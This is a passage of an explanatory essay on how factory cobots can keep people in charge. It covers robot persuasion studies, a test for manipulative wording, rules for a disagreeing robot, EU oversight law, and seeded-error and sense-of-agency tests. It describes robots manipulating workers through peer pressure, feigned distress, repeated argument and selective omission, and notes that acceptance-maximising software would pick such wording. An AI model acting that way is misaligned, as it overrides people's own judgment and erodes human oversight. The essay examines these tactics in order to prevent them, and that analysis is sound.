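A robot can mislead people without showing charm or distress. Research on emergencies raised the problem of people trusting robots too much under time pressure. Mirsky cites work by Robinette and colleagues showing that trust depends strongly on how consistently a robot seems to perform, especially when time is short. Consistency is a reasonable basis for trusting a cobot with routine steps, but a good record at fetching housings doesn't show that it can judge a crooked cover.

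In a more recent classroom study, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot. Every student produced evidence for the correct solution, and the robot then defended a wrong one in neutral language. Three students agreed with it immediately, 11 more agreed after a debate, and eight never agreed. The study was small and didn't compare the robot with a human or a written argument, so it can't show how much the robot itself contributed to their agreement. Adolescents may also defer more readily than experienced workers.

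Still, most of the students who gave in did so during the debate. If the robot had stated its solution once and not argued for it, it might have misled three students instead of 14. An assembler may feel a thread catching without being able to explain what feels wrong, and shouldn't have to win an argument before the robot lets them stop. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that robots should signal uncertainty when their information is less reliable. This would help only if the robot could detect when it was likely to be wrong.

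### Telling information from manipulation

A ban on robots influencing people would also ban useful warnings, because a warning works by influencing the person who hears it. A better test is whether the person would object if they learned why the robot chose its words. Nobody would mind learning that a robot shouted "Hand!" because people react quickly to a short word, but they probably would mind if it said "I'm scared" because claiming to be afraid made people less likely to switch it off.

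The test is useful for a robot that words its requests to get more people to accept them, because a higher acceptance rate doesn't show why people agreed. MICoBot, for example, achieved a higher rate by negotiating. Suppose a factory robot has tried three sentences many times and recorded the results.

| Sentence | Requests accepted | Would the assembler object to the reason for choosing it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
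| "I can't reach the cover. Could you fetch it?" | 60% | No, if it is true and the robot chose it to explain the problem |
| "Could you fetch the cover? Everyone else on this shift has." | 75% | Probably, because it uses their colleagues to put pressure on them |
| "Please help, or I'll have failed again." | 85% | Yes, because the robot has no such feelings |

Software that maximized acceptance would choose the third sentence, even though nobody had told it to manipulate anyone. Requiring every sentence to be true wouldn't solve the problem, since the second could be true. The robot might also truthfully say that the assembler would fetch the cover faster, but leave out that it could do so itself in another 20 seconds. The test therefore has to cover what the robot leaves out as well as what it says.

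Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 works on humanlike chatbots in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* and found related concerns. In several, the concern is that simulated empathy can influence behavior or make people less vigilant. Whether humanlike design is acceptable depends on the context, disclosure and whether people knowingly treat the interaction as make-believe, so the works don't support a general verdict for or against it. An assembler who enjoys a robot's jokes and knows that a program writes them may not object to them.

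The test can mislead because people may not object to an influence that harms them, particularly if they are used to it, and may object to harmless details of the software. It also relies on a hypothetical discovery, which a designer could always imagine going well. A factory could make the test more realistic by showing assemblers the sentences the robot can use, the ones it rejected and the measure it is designed to improve. If the employer would rather not disclose this, the wording has probably failed the test.

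### Rules for a robot that disagrees

The research supports several rules for what a cobot says, and each has a cost.

| Rule | Reason for it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the reason for a refusal and say what would change it | The person can correct a false assumption | It takes time, and people can learn what to say to get past the robot |
| Offer an alternative if there is one | The work can continue | People may take the robot's option without looking for a better one |
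| Make a request or objection once, and repeat it only if something has changed | Repetition can wear down people who are right | A person may miss a correct warning |
| Never express fear, pain or disappointment | People may obey out of pity | The robot loses a way to deter someone from doing harm |
| Leave small talk to the person, and stop it during critical steps | People feel they have to answer | There is less rapport, and dull work may feel duller |

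A cobot can give its reasons briefly. Vered and colleagues, whom Mirsky cites, found that operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could request information as needed than when it gave them a fixed sequence of explanations. A cobot could say "The cover is crooked" and give the measurements only if the assembler asks, "How do you know?"

The rule against repetition needs an exception for danger. If a grinder drowns out the robot's warning that "There's a hand in the fixture", the robot should repeat it and keep the housing where it is. But if the robot asks for help and the assembler says no, it may add only one relevant fact the assembler didn't know, such as that it can't use scissors. After that, the robot shouldn't ask again, because it would be adding nothing new. It should do the step itself if the assembler agrees, or wait.

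Giving up emotional appeals matters little at the pump bench, because the arm can already refuse to make a dangerous movement. It matters more when the assembler is about to do something dangerous by hand, because the robot can then only speak. Even then, "The blade is still turning" gives the assembler a better reason to stop than "Please don't, I'm worried about you."

The rule on small talk is the one assemblers are most likely to want to change. One participant in the 2025 study by Pineda and colleagues said that someone doing such work every day would eventually want to talk to something, preferably a person, but otherwise the robot. An assembler alone on a night shift could switch conversation on. The robot should also be able to end it, for example by saying "I'll be quiet while you drive these screws", so that the assembler doesn't have to choose between being polite and watching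 the thread.

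## Judging whether people keep the final say: legal duties and tests

A factory can adopt rules like these voluntarily, but European law will soon require something similar to the first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines that companies sell or start using in the EU. Its Annex III requires certain machines to respond to people appropriately, for instance in words or gestures, and to tell operators what the machines are going to do and why.

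This clause belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing fatigue and stress. It requires only an explanation, so an arm that announced "I'm lowering the housing so you can reach the screws" could comply without waiting for an answer. Other parts of the annex come closer to requiring that people keep the final say.

| Requirement in Annex III | At the pump bench | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
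| The machine stays within its defined task and movement space | The arm can't start on the next bench's pumps | Who defines the task |
| People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | The assembler can redirect an arm that is coming too close | Corrections that have nothing to do with safety |
| If one control device performs several actions, it displays the chosen action and has the person confirm it where necessary | A microphone seems to fit this description, so the robot might have to ask, "Left housing. Bring it?" | When confirmation is necessary |
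| Restarting takes a deliberate action on a control, unless another way is safe | A stray "okay" shouldn't restart the arm | Whether a spoken word can count as deliberate |

The speech clause and the first two rows apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation doesn't define this phrase, but a recital describes machinery that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202*, called such machines cobots, but the adopted recital dropped the name. A cobot that learns from an assembler's corrections fits the description, and one with a fixed list of voice commands probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the description covers a cobot whose language model never changes after sale.

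The requirements apply from 20 January 2027, which gave companies 42 months to prepare, according to the safety company Pilz. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies, which has no equivalent clause about speech. Harmonized standards on AI in machinery are not yet available, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP points out, so manufacturers will have to work out for themselves how much explanation is enough.

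### Who has to comply

The manufacturer is responsible for meeting these requirements, but the manufacturer may not be the company that built the arm. An arm without a tool can't perform a specific application, so it probably counts as partly completed machinery. Whoever adds the gripper, fixture and voice software to make a working pump station is then the manufacturer, even if a factory builds the station for its own use. Adding speech later could also make the factory responsible, if the original maker hadn't planned for speech and the change creates a danger that requires new guards or protective devices.

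The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists safety components that use machine learning among the products that a third party must assess. This would cover a trained camera system that stops the arm when it detects a hand, but not a language model that only works out which housing the assembler wants.

The regulation also requires that safety software in certain self-evolving machines can record its decisions, and that the data remain available for a year. The records serve only to show the authorities that the machine complies. An assembler whose employer blames them for an accident couldn't use this rule to see the data, so workers need a separate agreement to get access. Liability law, rather than this regulation, determines who pays for an injury.

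### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this role must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
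- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which is called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

This covers refusing and stopping, and to some extent changing and undoing, but not setting the goal or approving each action in advance. The overseer could also be a supervisor at a screen rather than the assembler whose hands are near the arm. The article requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to catch the system's mistakes.

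Article 14 will never apply directly to most cobots, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These will cover only high-risk AI, such as some safety components, and a recital excludes software that solely provides assistance, automation or convenience. The software that chooses which housing to fetch would therefore probably fall outside the new requirements, although it makes many of the decisions that an assembler would want a say in.

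Article 14 could still apply in some workplaces by another route. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields in which stand-alone AI systems can be high-risk. The employment category includes software that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behavior. A system that stopped giving an assembler screwdriving tasks after a morning of poor work might qualify.

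| Rule | Which cobots it covers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation, general requirements | New cobots, except those specially built for temporary research use in laboratories | 20 January 2027 |
| Its clauses on explaining and correcting | Those with self-evolving behavior | 20 January 2027 |
| Article 14 itself | Those whose software is high-risk because of its use in employment | 2 December 2027 |
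| Matching requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Those whose AI is high-risk for safety reasons | By 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, none of these rules yet applies to a new cobot.

The United States has no comparable federal rule on how a robot must communicate. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about machine guarding and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. This duty falls on the employer, not the robot's maker, and concerns only injuries, so an employer wouldn't violate it by using a robot that repeatedly but safely brought the wrong housing.

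### A test at the bench

A cobot could meet every one of these requirements and still move too quickly for the assembler to refuse. A factory therefore needs to test whether people can use their powers during real work. It could do this in five steps:

1. List the decisions people should hold, together with the assemblers who will hold them. At the pump bench, these might include which housing to bring, when to turn it and whether to force a crooked cover.
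2. Seed wrong proposals. For example, the robot proposes the left housing when the job sheet calls for the right one, or offers to let go while the clamp is open. In some trials, its words should be correct and its movement wrong.
3. Interrupt motions. At random moments, a tone in the assembler's earpiece tells them to stop or redirect the arm, and the testers measure how far it travels after they start to speak.
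4. Have people refuse and change their minds. They say yes and then no, reject the same proposal twice, and withdraw a standing permission halfway through the morning. The robot fails if it ignores the latest answer, asks again without new information or does the same thing another way.
5. Repeat the test with a grinder running, under a tight production target and after several weeks of use.

The last step matters because people's attention changes. For instance, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a test on the first morning could give much too favorable a result.

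Testers should use foam housings for any seeded error that could hurt someone, and leave the safety-rated limits on. Assemblers should know that the test includes seeded errors, but not when the errors will occur. The employer should promise not to discipline anyone for their results, or people who suspect a test may refuse every proposal.

The deliberate robot errors in Mol and colleagues' rotary-tool experiment were a simple version of the second step. When people supervised the robot and could stop it with a button, the median score for accidental damage was 5,269 points, and at least three quarters of the scores were above 3,900. When people steered the tool and the robot only pressed it down, the median was 21. The scores varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant, but they show that an error can cause damage before anyone reacts. Testers should therefore measure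 the damage as well as whether the person pressed the button. Mol and colleagues don't report how many of the errors people caught.

### What an approval rate hides

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and two assemblers each approve 98% of them.

| | First assembler | Second assembler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proposals approved | 980 of 980 | 960 of 980 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
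| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are really deciding, since the first assembler catches every mistake and the second catches none. Counting how often people take part doesn't show it either. In the computer-maze study, the language model recommended a direction every time it gave the person the first move.

Seeded errors give a more useful figure. If people catch 28 of 40, the catch rate is 70%, and the other 30% of wrong actions go ahead. At 80 questions a day, a robot that is wrong 1% of the time would make 0.8 wrong proposals a day. People would miss 0.24 of these a day, or about one every four working days. Whether this is acceptable depends on the action. A factory might tolerate one wrong housing a week, but not an unwanted turn while someone's hand is in the way.

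Forty errors are also too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, the true share that people miss could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 45%. The total can hide differences between people. If four assemblers each faced ten errors, the 28 catches could come from two people who caught all ten and two who caught only four each. Testers should therefore look at each person's results to find out who needs a clearer display or a slower pace. They should also count the correct proposals that people refuse, because someone who refuses every proposal will catch every error.

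A test can make people look more attentive than they usually are. If testers plant 40 errors among 400 questions, one question in ten contains an error, which gives the assembler good reason to stay alert. At a more realistic rate of one in 100, the test would need 4,000 questions to include the same 40 errors. At 80 questions a day, that would take one assembler 50 working days, or ten assemblers one working week. A small factory may have to accept the less realistic test and treat its catch rate as an overestimate.

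### How many stops are enough

A spoken stop that works in all 60 trials could still fail nearly 5% of the time in use. With a true failure rate of 4.9%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial, because 0.951 to the 60th power is about 0.05. The trials therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 5%, at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

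| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the result allows, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 stops failed, the limit would rise to about 7.7%. If an assembler said "stop" three times a day to an arm that misses 5% of stops, the arm would keep moving about once every seven working days. That failure rate might be acceptable if the spoken command is a convenience, but not if it replaces the safety-rated stop.

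The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't influence one another. Sixty stops by one person with a clear voice are weak evidence that the stop will work for a colleague who stammers. Testers should report each condition separately. If the stop never failed in 180 quiet trials but failed in 6 of 60 with the grinder running, the overall failure rate would be 2.5%, but someone working near the grinder would face a rate of about 10%.

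### Asking people whether they feel in control

These tests measure what people can do. Researchers also measure how much control people feel they have, usually with a questionnaire. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm toward objects with a joystick while software mixed in its own commands. The direction of the arm's movement was:

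α × the robot's command + (1 − α) × the person's command

The value α set the robot's share of the steering, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the person pushed right while the robot's command was straight ahead, the arm would move about 18 degrees away from the person's direction at α = 0.25 and about 72 degrees at α = 0.75.

People then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Their ratings fell as α rose, so in this experiment the feeling of control broadly matched how control was actually divided. Higher ratings also went with longer, less efficient paths. A factory that judged a cobot only by its speed could therefore choose the setting that gave people the least sense of control.

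The match was only rough, though. When two settings differed by 0.1, most participants thought they were equal. A company that raised α by 0.1 every few months might take over most of the steering without anyone noticing. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so they could stop it at any time. But they felt little control over it, presumably because they couldn't choose where it went.

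In a second part of the experiment, people could set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. They kept it at or near 0.5 in just over half of the 192 trials, and in two thirds of trials they didn't change it partway through. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people. An assembler who never changes how often a cobot asks for approval may likewise have no view on the setting, so the employer shouldn't treat the setting as the assembler's choice.

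Collier and colleagues also suggest monitoring the person's sense of control during the work by measuring the angle between their command and the arm's movement. This could reveal a robot that often overrules people, but it would miss persuasion. If the robot said "Straight ahead is quicker" and the person pushed the joystick that way, the angle would be zero.

### Measuring control by time judgments

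Researchers can also measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to perceive the gap between their action and its effect as shorter than it was, which psychologists call intentional binding. Suppose a lamp comes on 500 milliseconds after someone presses a button, and they estimate the gap at 440. The error is −60 milliseconds, and a more negative error suggests a stronger sense of agency.

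*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this method to study how people feel about instructions they give. In one experiment, 50 people played an online game. In some rounds, they pressed a left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a character then moved that way, winning or losing points. In other rounds, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

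The average error, adjusted for the length of the gap, was −42 milliseconds between the key press and the voice, and +31 milliseconds between the voice and the movement. The researchers conclude that people felt agency over the computer's reply but not over the final movement. However, adjusted errors normally average about zero across a whole experiment, so a negative error for one gap tends to produce a positive one for the other. It is therefore safer to conclude only that people felt less agency over the movement than over the reply.

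The time judgments were about the same whether or not people had chosen the direction. When the researchers asked directly, people mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they hadn't if the computer had chosen it. The direct question was clearly more useful as a test of final say. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, also used a questionnaire, and notes that researchers have recently questioned whether implicit measures such as time judgments predict outcomes for users.

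Even asking people directly how much control they felt can mislead. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which each participant stood with their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants felt some control over the experimenter's arms, and more if a voice told them beforehand what the hands would do. A cobot that says "Turning the housing" just before it moves might similarly make an assembler feel in control of a turn they never chose. The announcement is still useful because it gives the assembler time to move their hand, but a high rating of control afterward wouldn't show that they had made the decision.

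Workload is just as easy to misread. On the usual questionnaire, NASA-TLX, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the experiment by Mol and colleagues, median effort was 13 out of 100 when people supervised and 68.5 when they did everything by hand. They felt about equally competent in both cases, with median ratings of 19 and 18.5 out of 21.

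Low effort may mean that the robot is helping or that the person has stopped checking, and seeded errors can help distinguish the two. Suppose an assembler's effort rating falls from 60 to 30 over six weeks. If they still catch 28 of 40 seeded errors, they have probably become more skilled, but if they now catch 15, they have probably stopped checking carefully. A test should report felt control, workload and the catch rate together. The most worrying combination is high felt control with a low catch rate, because an assembler who feels in control has no reason to complain.

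### What a design checklist can do

Designers can look for some problems before they have a robot to test by using the HRI Value Compass, an online checklist for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). The checklist covers 8 values and 26 topics, drawn from earlier research and two focus groups with experts (*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, 2025). Users first describe who will use the robot, where and why, then answer questions about each topic and receive a summary of their answers.

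Two topics are especially relevant to final say. "Manipulation" covers robots that influence people through persuasion and nudging, perhaps in the interests of the company that made them. This topic could prompt a cobot's designer to ask whose production target the robot's suggestions serve. "Control" means that the robot "does not physically constrain or force the user." An arm that brings the wrong housing before anyone can refuse meets this definition, so its designer could truthfully report no problem with control.

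The fuller entry in the HRI Value Compass's *Agency* section adds that people should be able to decline or override a robot's suggestions. It also describes research in which people accepted repeated reminders to take medicine. Repeated requests at a workbench are different, because the assembler may have refused for a good reason. Users of the checklist have to make judgments like this themselves.

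Twenty researchers tried the tool on two imaginary scenarios each, in sessions that lasted 70 minutes on average. They gave it 4.10 out of 5 for helping them think about aspects they hadn't considered, but only 2.90 for whether they would use it in future. These ratings may be too favorable, because another 26 people who signed up didn't finish and participants were recruited through professional contacts. The study also didn't compare them with people who had no checklist. It is reasonable evidence that users feel the tool broadens their thinking, but not that the tool leads to better robots.

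No checklist can establish that people have the final say, because the answers describe what a designer intends or believes. A designer may sincerely believe that "the assembler can refuse at any time" and be wrong when the grinder is running. This tool also focuses on social robots. It lists no negative topics under welfare, which includes physical safety, possibly because people don't consider social robots capable enough to be dangerous, but a cobot holding a 3 kg housing could injure someone. A factory could still use the checklist to list the decisions for the first step of the test if assemblers answer the questions too, because the focus groups consisted of experts, who may not know which decisions matter most to someone fitting covers all day.
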